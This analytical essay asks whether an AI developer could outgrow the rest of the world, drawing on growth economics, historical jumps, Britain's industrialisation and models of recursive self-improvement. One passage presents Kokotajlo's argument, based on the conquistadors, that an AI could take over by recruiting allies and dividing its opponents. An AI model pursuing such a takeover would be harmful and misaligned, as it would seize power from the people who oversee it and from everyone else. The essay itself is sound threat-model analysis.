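In step 4 of the argument, Grace assumes that an innovation would cause a long run of faster growth. Dosi and colleagues explain why a single innovation is usually not enough. A successful product such as the iPhone raises its maker's sales, but then rivals imitate it, and eventually most people who want one have one. To keep growing faster, the company needs a sequence of new products or years of rising productivity. Its lasting advantage is the ability to keep producing these, and no single product has to be far ahead of its time.

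Control of a scarce input could be a lasting cause of faster growth, even without better ideas. Easterly and colleagues, for example, list diamonds among the reasons for Botswana's growth. Other lasting causes could be legal protection, such as drug patents, or better secrecy, as in Kokotajlo's example of a leader that publishes nothing. Size could also be a lasting cause, if larger groups grow faster because they are larger.

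Suppose a company has a permanent contract for 60% of all new AI chips. Its share of the world's computing power will approach 60% as old chips wear out, even if its chips and software are no better than anyone else's. If the contract is for 40%, its share will approach 40%.

Grace also says that nobody else can have "anything close" to the cause. What counts as close depends on the remaining gap in growth rates. Suppose an innovation adds 100 percentage points to a company's growth rate, and everyone else has a version that adds 90. The gap is then 10 points, and the company with 0.05% of world output needs 75 years to overtake everyone else, instead of the seven and a half it would need if nobody else had the innovation.

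If only a few rivals have the cause, the result depends on how large they are. OpenAI and Anthropic have 11% and 6% of the world's AI computing power. If they grew equally fast and left everyone else far behind, they would end up with about 65% and 35%. OpenAI would have overtaken the rest of the world even though Anthropic had the same cause of growth, while Anthropic could not do so however fast the two grew. A group can therefore share the cause with rivals and still overtake the rest of the world, but only if it is larger than all of those rivals combined.

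The last step, from a lasting cause to a big jump, is less secure because "jump" can mean three things.

| Meaning of "jump" | Example | Does a long run of faster growth need it? |
|---|---|---|
| A sudden rise in capability | An AI system becomes ten times as productive overnight | No |
| A lasting rise in the growth rate | A company starts to grow 5 points faster than the world and continues for 150 years | Yes |
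| A large distance from rivals | A company has a source of growth that no rival of similar size has | Yes, in the cause of growth, though the distance in capability can build up slowly |

Any of these can happen without the others. If a developer released a far better AI system for everyone to use, the world's capability might rise suddenly without any group getting ahead. The company that grows 5 percentage points faster each year never jumps ahead suddenly, but it would have about 1% of world output after 59 years and 7% after a century.

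Grace's argument shows that overtaking the world through a long run of growth requires a lasting cause that rivals of similar size lack, but it doesn't show that anything has to happen suddenly. People who argue that no single group can pull away because AI progress has been smooth are using the first meaning of "jump", but their argument needs the third.

### Two arguments for a sudden jump

Grace also considered two reasons why AI might give one group a sudden jump. The first is that human-level AI would be such a powerful innovation that growth would shoot up. She agreed it would be extremely useful, but a large gap between today's AI and human-level AI doesn't mean that anyone will close it in a single step. If somebody invented human-level AI tomorrow, that would be a jump, which she took as evidence that it won't happen tomorrow.

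Grace argued that if AI approached the human level gradually, other groups would probably be close behind the leader, unless the leader was something like a secret military project. She was answering the objection that however slowly AI reaches the human level, it might become a superpower soon after. She expected weaker self-improving systems to come first, so the whole field would already be moving fast. She also saw no reason to expect the first attempt at a self-improving AI to succeed without limit.

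She made an exception for an AI that needed only a few days to become as productive as the rest of the world combined. Such an AI could probably stop its rivals however close they were, but she had not seen good evidence that such fast growth was likely. To go from 0.05% of the total to half in three days, an AI would have to double in size relative to everyone else about every seven hours.

In the 2021 interview *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, Grace told Filan that AI had often taken decades to go from below human level to far above it in the narrow tasks she had looked at, though she had not checked this systematically. People had often cited such tasks to her as evidence that AI passes through human level quickly. Chess programs played at roughly amateur level from the start and took about 50 years to become better than any human. AI has advanced much faster since 2021 than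 chess programs did, and those programs did not help to design their successors, so the 50 years are a poor guide to how long more general systems will take.

The best reply to Grace is that a rival only a few months behind may still be far less capable. Suppose capability grows tenfold every month once AI reaches human level, and the second group follows the same path three months behind. The leader is then 1,000 times more capable, although the second group will have the same technology three months later. At that speed, a company could grow 1,900-fold in a little over three months. The exception Grace allowed would then cover leads of months as well as days. The case therefore depends on how fast growth becomes and how long the leader's head start is, and gradual progress up to human level doesn't determine either.

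The second argument is that intelligence might rest on a single principle. Whoever discovered it would go from having nothing to being able to build the smartest thing ever "in an afternoon" and extend it indefinitely. Grace had heard no good reason to think intelligence works like this, and pointed out that being able to imagine such a principle is not evidence that it exists.

A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. A system with many parts may be of little use until the last part is in place, so the group that adds it could see a sharp rise in capability. But rivals would probably have access to the other parts too, and would need only the same missing piece. Simpler discoveries are also harder to protect. If one group can put a principle to use in an afternoon, a rival could do so about as quickly once the secret leaked or someone else worked it out. A simple principle could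 therefore explain a sudden rise in capability much more easily than a lasting lead.

### Questions to ask about a claimed cause

A useful explanation of sustained faster growth names a shared cause that people could have looked for before the growth happened. "Momentum" and "good execution" usually just describe the growth again. If each good year has a different explanation, one should ask what produced all of them, and treat the run as luck if nothing did. For Anthropic's growth in 2026, plausible causes include rising demand for AI, the quality of its models, and its access to computing power.

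Rising demand for AI also helps OpenAI, Google and other developers. It could make all of them grow much faster than the world economy, but it could not take Anthropic past half of the world economy unless Anthropic was larger than the other developers combined. Access to computing power isn't unique to Anthropic, since the companies it rents from have other customers. Better models would be more likely to let Anthropic outgrow its rivals, but only for as long as those rivals could not match them.

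**Does faster growth last as the group grows?** Anthropic's revenue grew about 148 points a year faster than world output at its third-quarter pace. Suppose it kept up that pace for one more year, and each later year's gap was 74% of the one before. Dosi and colleagues measured that persistence for the computer maker Digital Equipment, which they single out as an outstanding case. Anthropic would then become about 300 times larger relative to everyone else and level off at roughly 14% of world output. To pass half, it would have to keep at least 80% of its growth gap from each year to the next.

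## Whether history contains a jump large enough

If inventions often gave one group a source of growth that nobody else could match, some company or country should already have used one to outgrow everyone else permanently. Checking this requires choosing past events that resemble the claimed jump, measuring how large each jump was, and finding out what happened to the group that made it.

In a good historical comparison, a single group controlled the advance and gained on a broad measure of capability. People often choose the wrong events because they start from famous inventions. The printing press, for example, changed the world, but no printer or country used it to outgrow everyone else.

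AI Impacts measures the size of a jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record has been rising by 2% a year and a new machine suddenly doubles it. Doubling would have taken about 35 years at the old pace, so the jump is worth 35 years. In general, a jump by a factor F is worth ln(F)/g years, where g is the earlier continuous growth rate.

The United States would need a threefold gain to match the rest of the world combined, equal to about 37 years of economic growth at 3% a year. A company with 0.05% of world output would need a gain of about 2,000-fold, or about 260 years of growth at that rate. A lead can also build up slowly, so slow gains in the historical record matter as well as sudden ones.

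### Thirty-eight technological trends

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the largest search for sudden jumps, conducted for AI Impacts. The researchers examined 38 trends, including building height, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the strength of chess programs. They collected many of the candidates by paying members of the public for examples. According to Discover, they wanted each example to come with records of some measure of success over time.

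Ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of its earlier path, and five more put one between ten and a hundred years ahead. Another 48 departed from a trend by at least ten years, but those trends were too short or too uneven for the departure to mean much. Grace warned that the data were often unreliable, but said she would be surprised if the list of clear jumps gained or lost more than three entries.

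The table covers seven of the ten largest jumps. The other three were the first two telegraph cables across the Atlantic and the George Washington Bridge in New York.

| Jump | Gain over the previous record | What happened to the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC (height) | 5-fold | Egypt held the record for nearly 4,000 years |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 (size) | 5-fold | It lost money for years and its owners sold it |
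| Paris Gun, 1918 (altitude of a shell) | 25-fold | Germany lost the war the same year |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 (speed) | 4-fold | Rival teams were already preparing to fly |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 (power for a given weight) | over 2,000-fold | The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 (speed) | 35-fold | The United States first launched its own that year |
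| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 (temperature) | 3-fold | Researchers found warmer ones by 1988 |

None of these jumps left anyone with more capability than the rest of the world combined. Egypt had the tallest buildings for longer than any company could expect to keep a lead, but this did not make its economy outgrow other economies.

Four of the ten jumps came from trends in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, where a technology had to pass a threshold before it counted. Aircraft became faster for years before they had the range to cross, so the first one to make the crossing beat the ships by a wide margin. Anyone watching both the speed and the range of aircraft could have predicted this. AI could produce a similar jump if systems improved steadily for years and then became good enough to replace a whole research team. Rivals on the same path would pass the threshold soon afterwards, as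 the competing aviators would have done.

Nuclear weapons drew on a newly discovered source of energy, needed a minimum mass of material to work, and cost the United States about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. By the time scientists understood that such a bomb was possible, building one was already worth a huge effort. The *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun were probably large jumps simply because nobody else had thought such a thing worth building.

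Large jumps are rare but not negligible. They accounted for about 14% of the progress in an average trend, and each trend had about a 0.1% chance of one per year, or roughly 1% per decade. The true rate for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers mostly studied trends where somebody already suspected a jump. Even so, Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought.

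Broader measures had fewer jumps. The 16 trends that tracked features of products, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, averaged 4.6 jumps of any size, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Nuclear weapons were thousands of times more powerful than other explosives of the same weight, but it's unclear whether they were a cheaper way to cause the same destruction. A jump in a single feature is therefore weak evidence of a jump in output or research capacity, which depend on thousands of features.

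The measured size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to earlier data. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing along a straight line or at a constant percentage rate. But warships had been growing faster and faster, and on a curve that allows for this, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead. Claims about AI need the same check, since a result far above a straight line may lie close to an accelerating curve.

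Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. These changes in rate matter more for overtaking the world than the jumps do. The brightest artificial light improved by about half a percent a year until the 1940s, then by an average of 90% a year for 65 years, mostly through lasers. If a company with 0.05% of world output grew by 90% a year while the rest of the world stood still, it would need about 12 years to match everyone else combined. But many laboratories built lasers, so no single group kept the faster rate to itself.

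### Humans and other species

Humans are the clearest example of a group that outgrew all the others. Grace argued in 2009 that this happened because almost no information passes between species. A chimpanzee cannot copy a spear design, hire a human toolmaker or read a manual, so humans kept the benefits of every improvement. Companies can copy one another's designs, hire one another's workers and read one another's manuals. The comparison would fit an AI project much better if the project could keep its discoveries completely secret.

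In a passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, Yudkowsky instead argues that the gap between humans and chimpanzees, which share 95% of our DNA, "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence. On this view, a mind could become far more powerful once it gains the last component of general intelligence.

Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so large gains in those abilities required little biological change once evolution began to favour them. AI developers already work hard to make their systems useful, so they should have found most of the easy gains. This is a good reason to expect fewer surprises in tasks that developers care about, but a weaker reason to expect fewer in abilities that nobody is measuring.

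It is hard to tell from the fossil record how much intelligence a larger brain adds, because the growth of our ancestors' brains doesn't directly measure this. Yudkowsky interprets that growth as evidence that extra brain size became increasingly worthwhile, presumably because the wiring had improved.

Even if the change in the brain was small, its effects took a very long time to appear. Modern humans existed for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed. Humans also outgrew other animals as a species, without any one band outgrowing all the rest.

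### Britain in the Industrial Revolution

Davidson, writing for Forethought, uses Britain to argue that the United States could pass half of world output. He writes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. But his footnote in Forethought's LessWrong version describes a rise from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. More than half of that period came before the Industrial Revolution, which began around 1760.

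The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain produced 1.1% of world output in 1500, 2.9% in 1700, 5.2% in 1820 and 9.0% in 1870. Over the 170 years from 1700 to 1870, Britain's economy became about 3.3 times larger relative to the rest of the world's by growing an average of only 0.7 percentage points a year faster.

If the United States started with a quarter of world output and made the same relative gain, it would reach about 53%. Davidson's claim that it could pass half still holds after the correction, but only narrowly. China would go from 17% to about 41%, and a company with 0.05% would reach less than 0.2%. In comparisons like this, a growth figure is misleading if it covers a much longer period than the event supposed to explain it.

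Britain lost its lead once other countries learned to emulate its Industrial Revolution. They had begun to do so by the late nineteenth century, and by the start of the twentieth the United States had the highest income per person, according to Broadberry's *British Economic Growth and Development*. He emphasises that the United States and Germany moved their workers out of agriculture later than Britain had. Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain* puts American output per industrial worker already 50% above the British level in 1870, when Britain's share of world output was near its peak.

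Britain's growth in output per person also slowed, from about 2% a year in the two decades before 1873 to little more than 1% a year from 1873 to 1899. By 2008, Britain's share of world output was back to 2.8% by Maddison's estimates, almost exactly what it had been in 1700.

Britain also depended on trade with the countries it was outgrowing. British incomes per person rose by 45% between the 1760s and the 1850s. *Britain Was Too Small*, a post by Hanson on Overcoming Bias, discusses an economic model in which they would have risen by only 5% if large barriers had cut off most of Britain's trade. Hanson concluded that the Industrial Revolution belonged to Western Europe as a whole, and that Britain gained little on its neighbours.

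That claim is too strong for the period up to 1870, when Britain's share of Western European output rose from 13% to 27%. It fits the longer record better, since Britain's share had fallen to 17% by 1973. Even Western Europe as a whole stayed well short of half of world output, growing from 22% in 1700 to 33% in 1870.

The United States made a much larger gain than Britain. Its share of world output rose from 1.8% in 1820 to 27% in 1950, helped by mass immigration and abundant land. Relative to the rest of the world's output, its output grew 20-fold. Its share then fell to 22% by 1973. In all of Maddison's estimates, which go back 2,000 years, no country produced more than a third of world output. The highest share was China's, at 33% in 1820.

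### Conquest by small forces

A group can also gain capability by taking it from others. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, describes three men who did this with tiny forces:

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and defeated the Aztec empire of several million people within about two years.
- Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and soon captured its emperor, although Spain took another 40 years to secure full control.
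- Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and by 1513 he had seized ports that controlled much of the trade in the Indian Ocean.

Kokotajlo thinks these men won because their technology, strategy and diplomacy were better than their opponents', though not by much. An AI might therefore take over without being stronger than everyone else put together, if it could win allies and turn its opponents against one another.

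Local allies did most of the fighting when Cortés conquered Mexico. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so the Spanish made up about 1% of his army. Kokotajlo treats recruiting these allies as part of the skill that won the war. But most of the army came from people who already wanted to overthrow the Aztecs, and an AI would need to find similar divisions to exploit.

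The more serious objection is that disease, not just the Spanish, defeated these empires. Matthew Barnett and others argued that it had wrecked their ability to resist, for example by destroying the Aztec army's chain of command. Smallpox swept through Mexico during the war, and the Inca empire was suffering from an epidemic and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. In response, Kokotajlo first limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", then dropped that limit after reading three history books.

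His best evidence is Afonso, who had no epidemic or civil war to help him and often faced enemies with more cannons. But Portugal had better ships, and Afonso only wanted to hold ports. Afonso's success therefore shows that a small force can control a valuable network without ruling the countries around it. The two American cases are mainly evidence about societies already in crisis.

None of the conquerors came close to outproducing the rest of the world. By Maddison's estimates, Spain produced 1.8% of world output in 1500 and 2.1% in 1600. Adding all of Latin America's output raises the 1600 figure to only about 3%, partly because the region's output had roughly halved since 1500. Kokotajlo's cases are good evidence that a small group can seize power, but they do little to show that it can outgrow everyone else.

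### The nuclear monopoly and Engelbart's team

A company with 0.05% of world output would need to grow about 2,000-fold to match the rest of the world. Nuclear weapons, with a gain of more than 2,000-fold, are the only one of the ten largest jumps of that size. The United States was already the world's largest economy when it built them, but its monopoly lasted only four years, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949 with help from spies inside the American project. The bomb also did little to raise American output, since explosives are a very small part of an economy.

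Engelbart's team more closely resembles a company that improves its own tools, and Hanson and Yudkowsky explain the team's failure differently. In *Friendly Teams*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts that even a trip into the future to see modern software would have helped the team much, because an effective tool needs thousands of small improvements as well as a few big ideas, and the small improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users.

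Yudkowsky blames the limits of what the tools could automate. A word processor, for example, may seem to make a writer 20% more productive but speed up the thinking behind the writing by only 2%. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Engelbart*, then imagines a 50% productivity boost that leads to a second boost of 10% and a third of 1%. The team ends up about 1.7 times as productive, which is too little to compete with a world that has a thousand times as many brains. A team that produces only 1% of the progress it relies on gains even less, because a 50% boost to its work speeds up that progress by just 0.5%.

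Yudkowsky thought it would be "a different story" if the tool were itself a mind that could take over more and more of the outside world's intellectual work. Engelbart's case is therefore good evidence against a company outgrowing the rest of the world if its tools still need people at every step, but much weaker evidence if its AI systems could do the research themselves.

### The argument over sudden progress

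Hanson's main reasons for doubting a local jump in AI come from this record. Most of the value of innovation has come from many small improvements, and he could not recall a small team gaining sudden power through tools that improved one another. He also thinks a capable mind depends more on a vast stock of knowledge and skills, which many groups build and share, than on a clever basic design. Finally, each successive revolution gave its early leaders less of an advantage over others. Humans almost completely displaced their closest relatives and farmers displaced most hunters, but industry spread from Britain to its neighbours within a few generations. Hanson attributes the shrinking advantage to information leaking more easily between groups.

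The last of these reasons would fail if one developer could keep its advances secret. Large language models have partly confirmed his point about knowledge, because they learn from enormous amounts of text by many people. But a company can copy a trained model in minutes, so each new worker no longer has to build up a rich stock of knowledge slowly.

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued in 2021 about whether AI progress would be gradual. Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds a machine that does a valuable job extremely well, somebody usually builds one that does it slightly worse. Investors then fund improvements to the weaker version, so the better one continues a visible trend. AI Impacts' results partly support him, since jumps were rarer in the measures people cared about most.

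Yudkowsky doubted that the world acts on opportunities so quickly. Years earlier he had pointed to Warren Buffett, whose company had earned higher returns than the economy for so long that chance was an unlikely explanation. Investors could have put hundreds of billions of dollars into it, but it grew mostly by reinvesting its own profits. Important opportunities can therefore stay open for a long time, and a group that takes one may surprise everyone.

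Christiano and Yudkowsky also forecast whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the standard in July 2025. Progress was faster than Christiano expected, but two companies got there in the same month, which is evidence against a single group being far ahead.

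Christiano's forecast of November 2026 is about AI takeover in general, which could involve many systems from several companies, so it is not an estimate of how likely one company is to outgrow the rest of the world.

### Jumps in recent AI models

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release widely because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, which puts Anthropic's lead over OpenAI at roughly four months of progress.

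Most of these tests measure how well a model can exploit a known software flaw. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May, serious flaws reported by 21 organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so more searching could explain much of the rise. In curl, which is heavily checked software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

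The size of a model's jump also depends on which trend it is measured against. Zvi's *Claude Mythos #3* reports an analysis by the writer Ramez Naam in which Mythos broke the trend for Anthropic's own models but not the one across all laboratories. Claude models had usually been behind OpenAI's, and this one moved narrowly ahead. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether the analysis was meaningful, but the distinction is still useful, because a company that catches up with its rivals can show a large jump over its own past models while gaining little or no lead over the best of its rivals' models.

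Seven months of progress is far less than the ten years that AI Impacts' study required for even a moderate jump. But AI now improves so quickly that a few months can make a large difference in capability. If capability quadrupled every year, for example, seven months of progress would multiply it by about 2.2. That rate is only an illustration, because Epoch AI's index doesn't measure capability in multiples.

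At that pace, the threefold gain the United States needs would take about nine and a half months of progress, not much more than the jump in Mythos Preview. But total American output would have to triple, and exploiting software flaws is a tiny part of it. A company with 0.05% of world output would need a jump equal to nearly five and a half years of progress, about nine times the one Epoch AI measured.

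## Whether AI research can drive runaway growth

Unlike a steam engine, an AI system might design a better version of its own kind. A company that built a good AI researcher could put it to work on the next one, so one good year would help cause another. This makes AI research the leading candidate for the shared cause in Grace's argument. The feedback could carry one group past the rest of the world only if it were strong enough to sustain itself and widened the group's lead over rivals with AI researchers of their own.

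### Returns on reinvested thinking

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to outperform people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) framed this quantitatively, asking how much more thinking an AI could do as a result of using its thinking to improve AI.

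He illustrated the question with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. Each splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The reaction grows exponentially if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies out if it leads to fewer than one. In Chicago the average was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the physicists shut the reaction down after 28 minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give an average of 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

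Yudkowsky did not claim that intelligence behaves like uranium. He used the example to separate three possible outcomes for AI:

- If returns are low, progress fizzles. Millions of copies of a brilliant scientist achieve little more than one copy, because the easy discoveries have gone.
- If returns are slightly above the break-even point, AI speeds up the whole economy. Hanson expected something like this, with world output doubling every month to every year and no single AI contributing more than a tiny part of the progress.
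- If returns are far above that point, one AI improves itself so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind.

Yudkowsky favoured the third outcome, partly because of human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as getting from earlier apes to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence did not become drastically harder to find. This is weak evidence about AI, because developers search for improvements in a completely different way than evolution does. Since then, economists have tried to estimate the returns to AI research using data on the research itself.

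### The threshold

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 and applies it to algorithmic efficiency, written A, which measures how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of capability. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train an equally good AI model, A doubles.

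Better technology (a higher A) can make further discoveries easier, because researchers have better tools, or harder, because they have already made the easy ones. The model combines these effects in one number, ε (epsilon), the percentage by which the rate of discovery rises when technology gets 1% better, with the number of researchers and other outside inputs held fixed. The rate of discovery is then proportional to A^ε. Dividing it by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to A^(ε − 1).

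If ε is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising as the technology improves. If ε is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is below 1, growth slows down unless someone keeps adding researchers or other inputs. In industries from farming to computer chips, ε has been well below 1. Studies of software suggest the same for AI as long as people do the research. When AI does the research, it adds a second route, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The question is whether the two routes together push ε above 1.

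Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, work through two cases, one on each side of the threshold. In both, a company has a fixed stock of chips, which can at first run one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers the company has doubled its efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. Further doublings raise this to four, then eight. Each doubling takes more papers than the last, three times as many in the first case but only one and a half times as many in the second.

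| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed, first case | Months taken | Papers needed, second case | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

In the first case, ε is about 0.4, and each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before. In the second, ε is about 1.4, and each doubling takes 25% less time. All the doublings in the second case add up to 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months, by which time the formula predicts infinite efficiency. Physical limits would stop the process earlier, but nobody knows how much earlier.

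AI does all of the research in both cases, yet the first doesn't lead to an explosion. Full automation of AI research is therefore not enough to prove that an explosion will follow, though people often treat it as proof, as Good did.

Progress can also be fast before it fizzles out. Eth and Davidson describe a case in which the first doubling of AI software quality takes a month and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. The software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. If a company with 0.05% of world output grew its output 30-fold while everyone else's stayed the same, its share would reach about 1.5%.

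### Estimates of the feedback

Eth and Davidson measure the feedback by r, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Once AI does the research, each doubling of software also doubles the research workforce, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

The advantage of r is that one can estimate it from past research. For image recognition, Epoch AI compared the fall in computing needed to train a system with the growth in the number of people publishing on the subject. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its other central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for the amount of data that systems need to learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

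Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these figures leave out. Developers improve models after the main training run, which might double r. Models also gain new abilities as well as becoming cheaper, which might double r again. With these adjustments, their best guess for r is 1 to 4. But the number of chips grew throughout the period the data cover, and allowing for a fixed stock lowers the range to 0.5 to 2. They put the chance of an explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming AI has fully automated AI research, the stock of chips stays fixed, and society does not prevent the explosion.

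The final range for r has the threshold of 1 in the middle, and the adjustments matter more than the measurements. The 1.4 for image recognition is not proof of an explosion, because it leaves out the correction for fixed hardware, which could push r below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues use newer data from large language models. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and multiply three quantities:

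1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1.
2. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency (one unit on the natural logarithmic scale) adds about 6.5 points to the index.
3. Each point on the index raises research output by some percentage, which nobody has measured well.

The product has to exceed 1, so each point must raise research output by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of 9% per point, which makes the product about 0.56. For the product to reach 1, AI would have had to make the staff roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, but that the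 feedback appears to be getting stronger.

That conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been improving tenfold a year, counting every stage of development. That figure gives a return to research of 2.1 and raises the product to about 1.2, just over the threshold. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and it applies only to people's work, which is one part of research. If researchers account for a third of the cost, as one estimate suggests, quadrupling their output raises total research output by only about 60%, and the product falls to about 0.2. With reasonable inputs, then, today's feedback could be anywhere from a fifth of the threshold to slightly above it.

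The 9% is also an average over more than a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests the newest models contribute much more than earlier ones did.

### Whether experiments need more chips

AI researchers have to test their ideas, which takes computing power. In 2024, only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing went into the final training of its models, and most of the rest went into experiments. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but the same number of chips, many of the researchers would be waiting for results.

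Past progress in algorithms may also have depended on bigger machines. According to work cited by Cunningham and colleagues, algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones, so some inventions may help only at a large scale. In the extreme case, the available computing power sets a limit beyond which better algorithms are no longer useful. A company with a fixed stock of chips would then stop making progress once it reached that limit, however capable its AI researchers were.

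Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers might design better tests, stop failing ones early, and work on areas that need few chips, such as prompting. But these substitutes may become less informative as the best systems grow. The one study that tried to measure directly how well researchers can substitute for experimental computing was inconclusive.

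If experiments do need chips, the company with the best AI researchers may not pull ahead. Anthropic was using about half as much computing power as OpenAI at the end of 2025, so it would have trouble outgrowing OpenAI through better software alone.

Training time may also slow growth. If every new system takes two months to train, there can be only six generations a year. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies would spend part of each efficiency gain on shorter training. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before, any number of generations would fit into 20 months. At 75%, they would fit into eight months. On this account, training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it.

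The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of the model) has a broader objection. Progress depends on the steps that are hardest to speed up, and research alternates between theory and experiment. If testing the next theory requires a bigger particle collider, even a brilliant AI will have to wait for someone to build it. He also points out that computers are already excellent research tools, yet decades of enormous improvement in them did not accelerate economic growth.

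If AI does 90% of the work of research instantly and the other 10% takes as long as before, research becomes only ten times faster. Eth and Davidson argue that human researchers would move to the tasks AI could not do. If AI did 95% of the tasks, people could put 20 times as much effort into the remaining 5%. That helps if the remaining tasks need more people, but it doesn't make a slow experiment run faster.

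Bottlenecks can also limit runaway growth to a short burst. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, training would still need half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI is better at some parts of research than at others. They think AI progress is likely to accelerate first in areas where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics, and perhaps much later in the work that makes up most of the economy.

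The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that the models predict infinite growth if returns to research are slightly above the threshold and a slowdown if they are slightly below it, so a small error in that estimate can reverse the forecast. It also cites a finding that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. This is good evidence that discoveries get harder, but weaker evidence that growth cannot accelerate. A company that halved the cost of running AI researchers could double their number on the same budget, without waiting the generation it takes a country to double its number of scientists.

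### The speed-up so far

Companies have given different accounts of how much AI speeds up their research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, though AI had automated some parts of it. According to 凤凰网's *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026), a Chinese news article that quotes the report, AI agents wrote most of the company's production code and fixed bugs, but people still had to review code changes before they were merged.

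In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, points out that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

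Both accounts could be true. AI can do a growing share of the work while total progress stays steady, if the work is also getting harder. Four releases in five weeks are also weak evidence of acceleration, because a company can release several versions of similar technology in quick succession.

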